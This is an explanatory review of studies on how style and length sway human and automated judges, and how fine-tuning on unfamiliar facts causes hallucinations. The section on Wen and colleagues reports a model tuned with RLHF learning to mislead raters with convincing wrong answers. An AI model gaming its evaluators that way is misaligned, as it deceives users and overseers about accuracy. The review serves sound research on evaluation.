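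A different group of workers rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered these ratings most, and factual errors much less. Ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2 13B, which Meta tuned with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that such tuning makes models more assertive, because the models differ in other ways too.

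### Planted errors against short or ungrammatical answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled accuracy more directly by planting errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, then edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others were correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50.

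Minor errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers. Major errors included false facts and bad advice. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The judges compared answers in pairs. They were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country (the "experts"), GPT-4 and another language model, Claude-1. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. For two answers with ratings A and B, the expected score of the first is

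1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%. The table leaves out the short versions of the flawed answers.

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
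| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

The crowd ranked long answers with major errors above short correct ones. GPT-4 and Claude-1 did not, but both ranked answers with several minor errors above a short correct answer, and answers with major errors above answers with bad grammar. GPT-4 sometimes preferred the false answer even after pointing out its errors. The experts ranked answers with major errors below all the others in the table.

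The crowd's ratings are so close together that they may partly reflect careless reading. The formula gives a correct answer an expected score of only 59% against one with major errors when the crowd judges, compared with 83% for the experts and 97% for GPT-4. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, so small differences between their ratings are unreliable. The preference for length is partly reasonable, because a 50-word answer can leave out things a reader wants, and the instructions for GPT-4 and Claude-1 listed level of detail among the criteria.

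Wu and Aji propose asking separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of asking which answer is better. When asked only about accuracy, GPT-4 reversed its earlier order, rating short correct answers at 1158 and long answers with several minor errors at 993. The crowd still rated the short correct answers lower, at 963 against 1036. Separate questions evidently help a judge that detects errors but gives them too little weight, and do little for one that misses them.

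### Raters with a time limit, before and after tuning

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the mistakes raters made in judging a model's answers before and after tuning. The study used reading comprehension and programming tasks, so it did not test closed-book recall. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters did not know whether an answer came from the starting model or the tuned one.

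| Task | Raters' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward based on general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Guessing between two answers would produce an error rate of 50%, so the raters' error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance.

The tuning had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passage, so training could reward arguments that sounded right but could hardly reward correctness. When they fixed these faults in the setup that used general chat preferences, and also switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering,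 accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. The raters' mistakes are still good evidence that tuning can make wrong answers harder for people to catch. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

### Length and formatting in automatic judges

Automatic judges are cheaper than human raters, but length affects their choices too. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ran the baseline model against itself, varying the instructions about length while the model's knowledge stayed the same. Its win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

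To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(d / s) + I)

M is the difference between the two models, and I adjusts for how difficult the prompt is. The middle term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the typical size of such differences. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Because tanh flattens out, each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The size of φ, estimated from the judge's past choices, shows how strongly length affects those choices. Setting d to zero estimates what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long.

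With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining gap may be due to bias, or the concise answers may have omitted something useful.

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Its users send a prompt to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The usual analysis gives each model a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B is logistic(β_A − β_B). In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

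P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z holds the style differences and γ their estimated effects. The effect was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models. Without length in the analysis, the effect of lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. After controlling for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

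In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. A neutral tone, defined as calm, factual and straightforward, did worse than every other tone except mildly negative. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the corrected ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

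### Why these corrections do not measure truth

A correction for length estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both were equally long. If the judge did not notice a false date, the date did not affect its choice, and adjusting for length cannot correct for the error. A wrong year also takes up as much space as the right one. A developer who relied on corrected win rates could therefore see them rise while the model recalls a smaller share of facts.

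The corrections can also remove real differences in quality. In the invented example of the novels, a length correction would discount both the tuned model's extra correct titles and its false ones. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Its regression uses votes on answers as the models happened to write them, so it cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

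Another weakness is that these corrections are checked against rankings and scores that may themselves be wrong. Dubois and colleagues treat a rise from 0.94 to 0.98 in their ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's as a success, but they also warn that Arena's voters may respond more to surface features than to factual accuracy. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores corrected for formatting remain highly correlated with the judge's original scores. This correlation is reassuring if the original scores were mostly right, but it isn't evidence that they were.

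### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges still show the bias, to varying degrees. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In the table, zero means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer.

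| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five automatic judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The preference for length is less consistent. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50 and could be chance.

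Because the content was the same, these pairs show how a judge chooses when only the formatting differs, not whether it would prefer a false answer with bullet points to a true one without. Wu and Aji's experiment is closer to that question, but their judges date from 2023. This preference still matters in a before-and-after comparison, because a judge that strongly favors formatting will report a large improvement if tuning adds headings but leaves the content of most answers unchanged.

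All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, but studies from the summer of 2026 still treat style as a problem. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrites scientific ideas in different styles without changing their content, and finds that style affects judges' evaluations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for the source of such biases in a judge's internal activity. One of its tests adds a plausible academic citation to a text and treats it as a surface feature. That classification is doubtful for factual questions, because a citation to a paper that does not exist is itself a hallucination.

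The judges in Soumik's test saw only the question and the two answers. Judging is easier with the relevant facts at hand, and *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models as judges under that condition. Nine language models turned short lists of facts into sentences. Some of the facts were true, and the researchers had altered others to make them false. The judges saw the list and scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences followed it, whether or not the facts were true. They scored fluency separately.

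Claude Opus 5 gave exactly the same score as the human annotators on 70% of a held-out sample, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 48%. The choice of judge also changed the main result. Altered facts lowered faithfulness by 0.05 points in the scores from Kimi K3, the judge the researchers relied on for the full experiment, and by 0.18 in those from DeepSeek.

Even Kimi scored sentences based on true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but sentences based on altered facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point gap is almost four times the effect Kimi was supposed to measure. Likewise, a judge that scores the tuned model's writing style slightly more leniently could agree well with people overall and still mismeasure the difference between the models before and after tuning. Kochelka and colleagues did not vary formatting or length, so their experiment does not show how much of the style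 bias disappears when a judge is given the facts.

Reference material does not guarantee a good result either. Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, collected over 7,000 answers to questions about scientific papers and had people label factual and language errors separately. They tested six existing hallucination detectors, some of which use reference texts. Most setups performed near or below chance.

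A judge's bias can also affect preference tuning, because the reward models it uses are a kind of automatic judge. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers a concise good answer to a longer, worse one. Models tuned with reward models that did better on this test gained more from AlpacaEval's length correction, which suggests their wins depended less on length.

### Why lists are hard to check

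None of these experiments tested lists on their own, so the explanation for why lists are hard to judge is partly inference. Each item in a list is a separate claim, and confirming one doesn't settle whether the next is true. In the invented list of novels, four of the ten titles are false, so a rater who looks up three at random has a one-in-six chance of finding all three genuine. If only one title were false, three checks would miss it 70% of the time.

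A rater who stops early may do worse than that. If lists get less accurate towards the end, as Min and colleagues found with biographies, someone who starts at the top will check the items most likely to be true first. False items also take longer to check, because one search can confirm that a novel exists, but a search that finds nothing may only mean that the title is obscure. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors, and median pay across their experiments was over £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore probably took less than three minutes, which isn't enough time to look up ten titles.

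Correct items may also make the false ones next to them more believable. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran reported this for automatic judges, but the evidence for people is indirect. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers' overall impression of an answer affected their marks for factual accuracy. Someone who recognises the first few titles in a list is likely to form a good impression of it. In Wu and Aji's study, one minor error lowered the rating of an otherwise correct answer by only 17 points with the crowd and 25 with the experts. But a small mistake deserves a small penalty, so this does not show that the surrounding facts made the error harder to notice.

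The way researchers collect marks can also hide the problem. Hosking and colleagues asked for one yes or no per answer, so a list with one false item got the same mark as a list with nine. Workers also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error (agreement was 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

Omissions are harder still to see, because a reader who doesn't already know what belongs in a list can't tell from the list that something is missing. Hosking and colleagues asked about ten kinds of error, none of which covered missing information. The judges in Kochelka and colleagues' experiment could find omissions only because they had the full set of facts. Kimi K3 found missing facts in 7 to 10% of the sentences from the smallest models.

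### Raters with more time, sources and expertise

One objection is that these experiments used the wrong raters, since people with the right sources, enough time and some expertise do much better. The same studies support this. When Hosking and colleagues checked the baseline answers themselves, they found almost five times the rate of factual errors that the crowd had found. Wu and Aji's experts separated correct answers from those with major errors far more clearly than the crowd did, although they spent only about two minutes on each comparison. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit.

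It is less clear which of these advantages matters most. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers could use Google, so access to sources was evidently not enough. The researchers suggest using trained and well-motivated annotators. But Wen and colleagues screened and trained their raters and paid them more for correct decisions. The raters who were programmers could also run the code for up to ten minutes, and they still misjudged almost half of the tuned model's programs. More time would probably have helped, though the study did not test this.

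Expertise did not remove the preference for length either. Even when Wu and Aji asked only about accuracy, the experts rated short correct answers at 1040 and long answers with several minor errors at 1044. With so few comparisons, the two scores are effectively tied, but the short answers should have scored clearly higher on accuracy.

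## Training on facts the model did not know: testing the same questions before and after

Lin and colleagues traced some of the false claims that followed fine-tuning to training answers containing facts the model did not know. To test that explanation properly, researchers have to establish what a model knows before tuning, then vary how much of the tuning data is new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

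### Sorting facts by what the model knew

The researchers asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions of the same kind and their answers. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer, using temperature zero, and 16 more answers at temperature 0.5. They sorted the questions by how many of the 170 answers exactly matched the correct one.

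| Category | Most likely answer | Other sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten prompts | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some prompts | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
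| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers read 100 of the answers that exact match had rejected. Ninety were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases of the correct answer or differed from it in how specific they were. After tuning, the models still answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which supports the Unknown label.

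### How learning unknown facts affected known ones

Every training set had 6,142 questions with correct answers, and the researchers varied which categories the questions came from. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which time the model answered every training question correctly. They noted which epoch had the best score on a separate development set, since a developer would stop early at that point. It was usually between the fifth and the tenth. The 10,481 test questions had no subjects or answers in common with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it already knew.

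| Training questions | All test questions, early stop | All, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, early stop | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered the HighlyKnown questions correctly with all ten prompts. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown facts, it got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, or nearly 1,100 of the 2,464 in the test. The fine-tuning answers were true, so the model can't have copied these errors from them.

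Stopping early avoided most of the damage. When half the training questions were Unknown, accuracy on the whole test was 43.0% at the early stop and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories), so at the early stop it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples from the training set hardly changed accuracy at that point but made a large difference after 50 epochs. The damage therefore depended on how many new facts the model had learned.

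Gekhman and colleagues summarise this with a regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same share for Unknown examples. The equation fits well overall (R² = 0.86) but less well at the extremes. It predicts 28.6% for a model that has learned a training set of only Unknown facts, but the actual figure was 25.8%. With half Unknown facts, it predicts 36.4%, and the actual figure was 38.8%. The damage may therefore grow faster than linearly as the share of Unknown facts rises.

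Training only on the facts the model knew best did not give the best results either. The model trained on MaybeKnown facts answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly at the early stop, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on HighlyKnown facts. Evidently, some tuning data can help a model use knowledge it had but did not reliably produce.

The researchers also kept the Unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was then 61.8% at both stopping points. But it answered fewer than 59% of the questions, so at the early stop it answered about 36% of the whole test correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers.

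### Accuracy on held-out facts that the model knew

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before tuning. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts held out of the training data.

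In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and held-out accuracy rose to 93%. As the model then learned the Unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. A copy trained only on the known facts stayed at about 96%, so practice at answering questions did not cause the fall.

Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. On MaybeKnown questions it dropped from about 64% to 43%, while training only on known facts left it at around 60%.

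The researchers then looked for ways to keep the benefits of tuning without the loss. A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to stored facts, so the researchers tried training each kind of layer alone.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
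|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT, all layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation, all layers | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | not applicable | 95.8% |

Attention-only training protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. Training one part of the feed-forward layers gave a result in between, where the model learned 24% of the new facts and still got 88% of the held-out facts right. Attention-only training suits a developer who wants to teach a format and doesn't need the new facts. It is less dependable than the table suggests, because in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training the whole attention block did not prevent the loss of old facts. To prevent it, the researchers had to restrict training to a single component of the block.

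Self-distillation allows the model to learn new facts but penalises it for drifting from an earlier version of itself. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then added the Unknown facts and continued training with two terms in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ × KL(saved copy ‖ current model)

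KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities for the next word or word fragment have moved from those of the saved copy. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments. With a larger λ, the model retained old facts better but learned new ones more slowly.

With self-distillation, held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard SFT. Penalizing changes to the model's parameters worked much less well and left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%.

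The penalty still worked when the researchers applied it only to the 76 most likely options at each position, but not when they applied it to 76 random options. The protection therefore seems to come from preserving the balance between plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece for the location of a city.

### Why new facts disturb old ones

Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage spread to kinds of question missing from the training data. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Accuracy on these questions fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds it had trained on. They suspected that the model had learned a habit of answering whether or not it knew the answer.

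Kaplan and colleagues compared this explanation with two others. New facts might use up limited storage and push out old ones, or interfere with old facts about things the model represents similarly. To separate the three explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and the number of facts were the same for both.

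The model learned all the invented facts in both cases, but the effect on real places was very different. With a million new facts, name-like places reduced held-out accuracy by about 39 points and random identifiers by about 4. The researchers also replaced one or two pieces of each name-like word with fragments of identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the losses rose steadily with the similarity to real names:

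| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Loss of held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If storage were the problem, a million facts about random identifiers should have done about as much damage as a million about places with realistic invented names. The evidence against the other explanation, that the model learned a habit of guessing, is weaker. A model could learn to guess about strings like Loc_fcfb46ee without starting to guess about Milan, and it might extend the habit more readily when the invented names look like city names, which would produce the same graded pattern.

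Kaplan and colleagues also give a simplified mathematical account of the interference. They treat the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. One training step on a new fact then changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by

change in score = η × a × ρ

where η is the size of the training step, a is how strongly the step favours that answer, and ρ is the similarity between the new subject's representation and the old one's. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. The model forgets Milan's country when the score of "Greece" overtakes that of "Italy". This is more likely when there are many similar new names, and when the right answer had only a narrow lead to begin with, which fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts.

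*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how the model processes the question. The researchers taught a model the birth year, death year, university and degree subject of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on people it had not seen, one attribute at a time. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it already knew.

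Dang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the tuned model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. Including a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and reduced the errors. They also found that errors spread most to questions with similar wording, even when the meaning differed. Similarity also predicted the damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, but there it was similarity between names.

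Even a few training questions about unknown people did considerable damage when they were the only questions about a given attribute. The same number did less harm when the training data also included questions about that attribute for known people. The overall share of new facts in a training set may therefore be a poor guide to the risk.

### Lost facts and facts the model can no longer produce

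Some apparent losses are only changes in format, as may have happened with the models that imitated ChatGPT. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions whose training answers included explanations. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA trivia questions fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the answer, for example when the model began correctly but continued into an explanation. With four example questions and answers in the prompt, the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

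In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the training and test questions called for the same kind of short answer, so format cannot explain the losses in the same way.

Even a real failure to recall a fact can be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, then tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those in the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered even though the people in that set never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly. Testing the model only at the low point would have suggested that the loss was permanent.

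Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that moves the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, toward the answers common in the new data. The shift preserves the differences between the old facts, so the model can recall them again when it reverses. When the researchers subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared. The slow decline at the end comes from separate changes to the representations of individual facts, which erase those facts.

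In an ordinary pretrained language model, recall recovered on its own only when the names in the new facts gave no clue to the answers. Removing one direction from each parameter update also restored old facts in that model. Kaplan and colleagues saw no recovery in their main experiment, where held-out accuracy fell and then levelled off. Self-distillation may have protected the model's access to facts as well as the facts themselves, but accuracy figures can't separate these two effects.

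### Instruction tuning and the choice of "before"

Ordinary tuning data is not sorted into known and unknown facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of instructions and answers used to train the early chat model of the same name. Many of the answers mention facts in passing, and a language model turned these into short questions. For the test, the researchers held out 229 questions about facts that the base model knew well.

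Llama 3.3 70B judged the general quality of the answers on 200 AlpacaEval instructions, comparing each answer with a reference answer. A tie counted as half a win.

| Model | AlpacaEval preference | Final factual accuracy | Change from the peak | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 0.820 | | |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 0.795 | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 0.852 | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
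| Attention-only | 47.2% | 0.860 | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

After standard SFT, the AlpacaEval judge preferred the model's answers nearly 12 points more often, but the model's factual accuracy fell slightly. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have missed this drop, and part of the gain in preference may be due to the style of the answers. The preference scores are also from the fourth epoch, while the final accuracy is from the fifth.

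The size of the factual loss depends on what the researchers compare the final model with. These are the scores for standard SFT after each epoch, with the corresponding number of correct answers out of 229:

| Epoch | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.795 |
| Correct answers | 188 | 188 | 193 | 199 | 184 | 182 |

The model finished training with 6 fewer correct answers than it had at the start and 17 fewer than it had after the third epoch. If the researchers had stopped after the third epoch, they would have reported that instruction tuning improved factual accuracy by almost 5 points.

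A developer deciding whether to tune the model at all would naturally compare the tuned model with the original, and that comparison gives weak evidence of harm. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 6 correct answers is statistically significant only if at most one question changed from wrong to right.

The starting score may also understate what the model knew. The 229 questions were HighlyKnown, so the model had answered them consistently when the prompt contained examples, yet it scored only 82% on them at the start of this test. This is probably because it had not yet learned how to respond to questions in this form. If so, the early gains came from learning the format and hid part of the later loss of facts.

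The peak avoids that problem because the model has learned the format by then, so it is the better starting point for judging whether further training did damage. However, the peak of 0.869 is the highest of many noisy scores from three training runs, so it is likely to be partly luck, which exaggerates the fall that follows. Kaplan and colleagues also measured all three methods from this peak, which came from the standard SFT run. Self-distillation and attention-only training both reached their own highest scores in the last epoch, so their "losses" of 1.7 and 0.9 points only show how far they were below the standard run's best score.

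A third comparison is between the tuned model and one that had the same tuning without the new facts. The first experiment included such a model, and it differed from standard SFT by about 18 points, slightly more than the 15-point fall from the peak. This comparison best isolates the effect of the new facts, because both models learned the format. The Alpaca experiment had no such model.

### Guesses about unfamiliar subjects, and longer answers

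Kaplan and colleagues' definition covers only questions that the model could answer before tuning. Tuning can also change how often the model makes up answers to questions it never knew how to answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied those questions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, so it learns a "blind guess" that does reasonably well on all of them. After tuning, it falls back on that guess when it meets an unfamiliar question. In one experiment, the researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, making half the answers to the unfamiliar ones B and half C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct answer. The less familiar the question, the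 closer its predictions came to an even split between B and C.

Another experiment trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and the model learned to say it mostly when a question was unfamiliar. When the researchers gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions instead, the model's refusals no longer depended on familiarity. This eases the doubt about Wee and Baghdadi's study, where the two training sets contained different proportions of "I don't know", because it shows that which questions have that answer matters as well as the proportion.

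For a long answer, a blind guess can be a full biography in the right style with invented details. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with Edith Wilson, the wife of US president Woodrow Wilson. A model tuned on detailed biographies of obscure people produces a life story in which she marries Lyndon Johnson, while a model tuned on one-line descriptions describes her only as a former first lady. This example is illustrative and not a measured result.

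In long answers, SFT models tuned on biographies and on summaries of films and books made fewer true claims and more false ones as the subjects became less familiar. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, Jim Henson's early puppet show, one model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. A version with further training to avoid false claims said only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

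This experiment did not vary the amount of unfamiliar detail in the SFT data, so it can't show how much of the problem that detail caused. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) rewrites tuning data to fit a model's knowledge. It reports reproducing the effect by varying only the share of known claims in otherwise identical instruction data.

### Model size and the questions left out

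Most of the controlled experiments used small models. PaLM 2-S was the middle of five sizes, and Kaplan and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the two larger of these three, learning new facts left held-out accuracy 11 to 12 points below that of the model trained only on known facts. In the smallest, the gap was about 18 points. The loss may therefore shrink with size, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Dang and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, which is still small compared with the leading models of 2026.

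Khalil and Mourad's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models suggests that the loss of accuracy does not depend only on model size. Gemma 3 12B correctly answered 72 of 100 questions about the areas of places before instruction tuning and 37 after, an even larger drop than the 27B version's. Mistral Nemo, which is about the same size as Gemma 3 12B, fell only from 71 to 63. They conclude that the loss depends on the particular tuning run, but we cannot tell from their test whether unknown facts in the tuning data caused it.

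Short questions let researchers sort facts by what the model already knew, but they are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need changes for long answers. They also fine-tuned on a single task, and early stopping may work less well in ordinary instruction tuning, where scores on different tasks peak at different times.

A test limited to well-known facts leaves out answers that tuning corrects and can miss losses on other facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' results, for example, the base model answered about 15 to 17% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly. Standard SFT left that at about 14%, but training only on known facts, which looked harmless on the main test, cut it to 4 or 5%. WeaklyKnown questions made up about 5% of the collection, so training only on known facts still did much better overall.

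## Tuning for accuracy directly: counting right and wrong claims in biographies and medical answers

In the experiments described so far, developers tuned models on instructions, conversations or new facts, and any change in accuracy was a side effect. Tian and colleagues made accuracy the goal. They had a program rank a model's own answers by how accurate they seemed, then used preference tuning to make the model favour answers like the higher-ranked ones. This method needs no human labels, which are expensive because a professional fact-checker takes about nine minutes to check one biography.

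### From sampled answers to training pairs

The researchers sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs. In each pair, the higher-scoring biography became the preferred answer, and the researchers dropped ties.

They tried two ways of scoring claims. FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia. The other method uses the model's own consistency and needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the untuned Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. If 16 of the answers agree, the claim scores 0.8, and the biography's score is the average over its claims. The questions have to be precise. If the question were only what Yo-Yo Ma plays, a model might answer "basketball" half the time, and the claim would score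 badly even though the model would answer "cello" if the question specified an instrument.

As the paper describes it, this confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, whether or not that answer matches the claim. A biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist would score as well on this point as one that calls him a cellist. The score rewards the model for writing about things it answers consistently, and only indirectly checks what it wrote.

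DPO then trains the model on the pairs. For each pair, it reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_w / q_w) − log(p_l / q_l)])

p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the better and the worse answer, and q_w and q_l are the starting model's probabilities for them. σ is the logistic function, and a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the starting one. The bracket is zero when training begins. It grows, and the loss falls, as the model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

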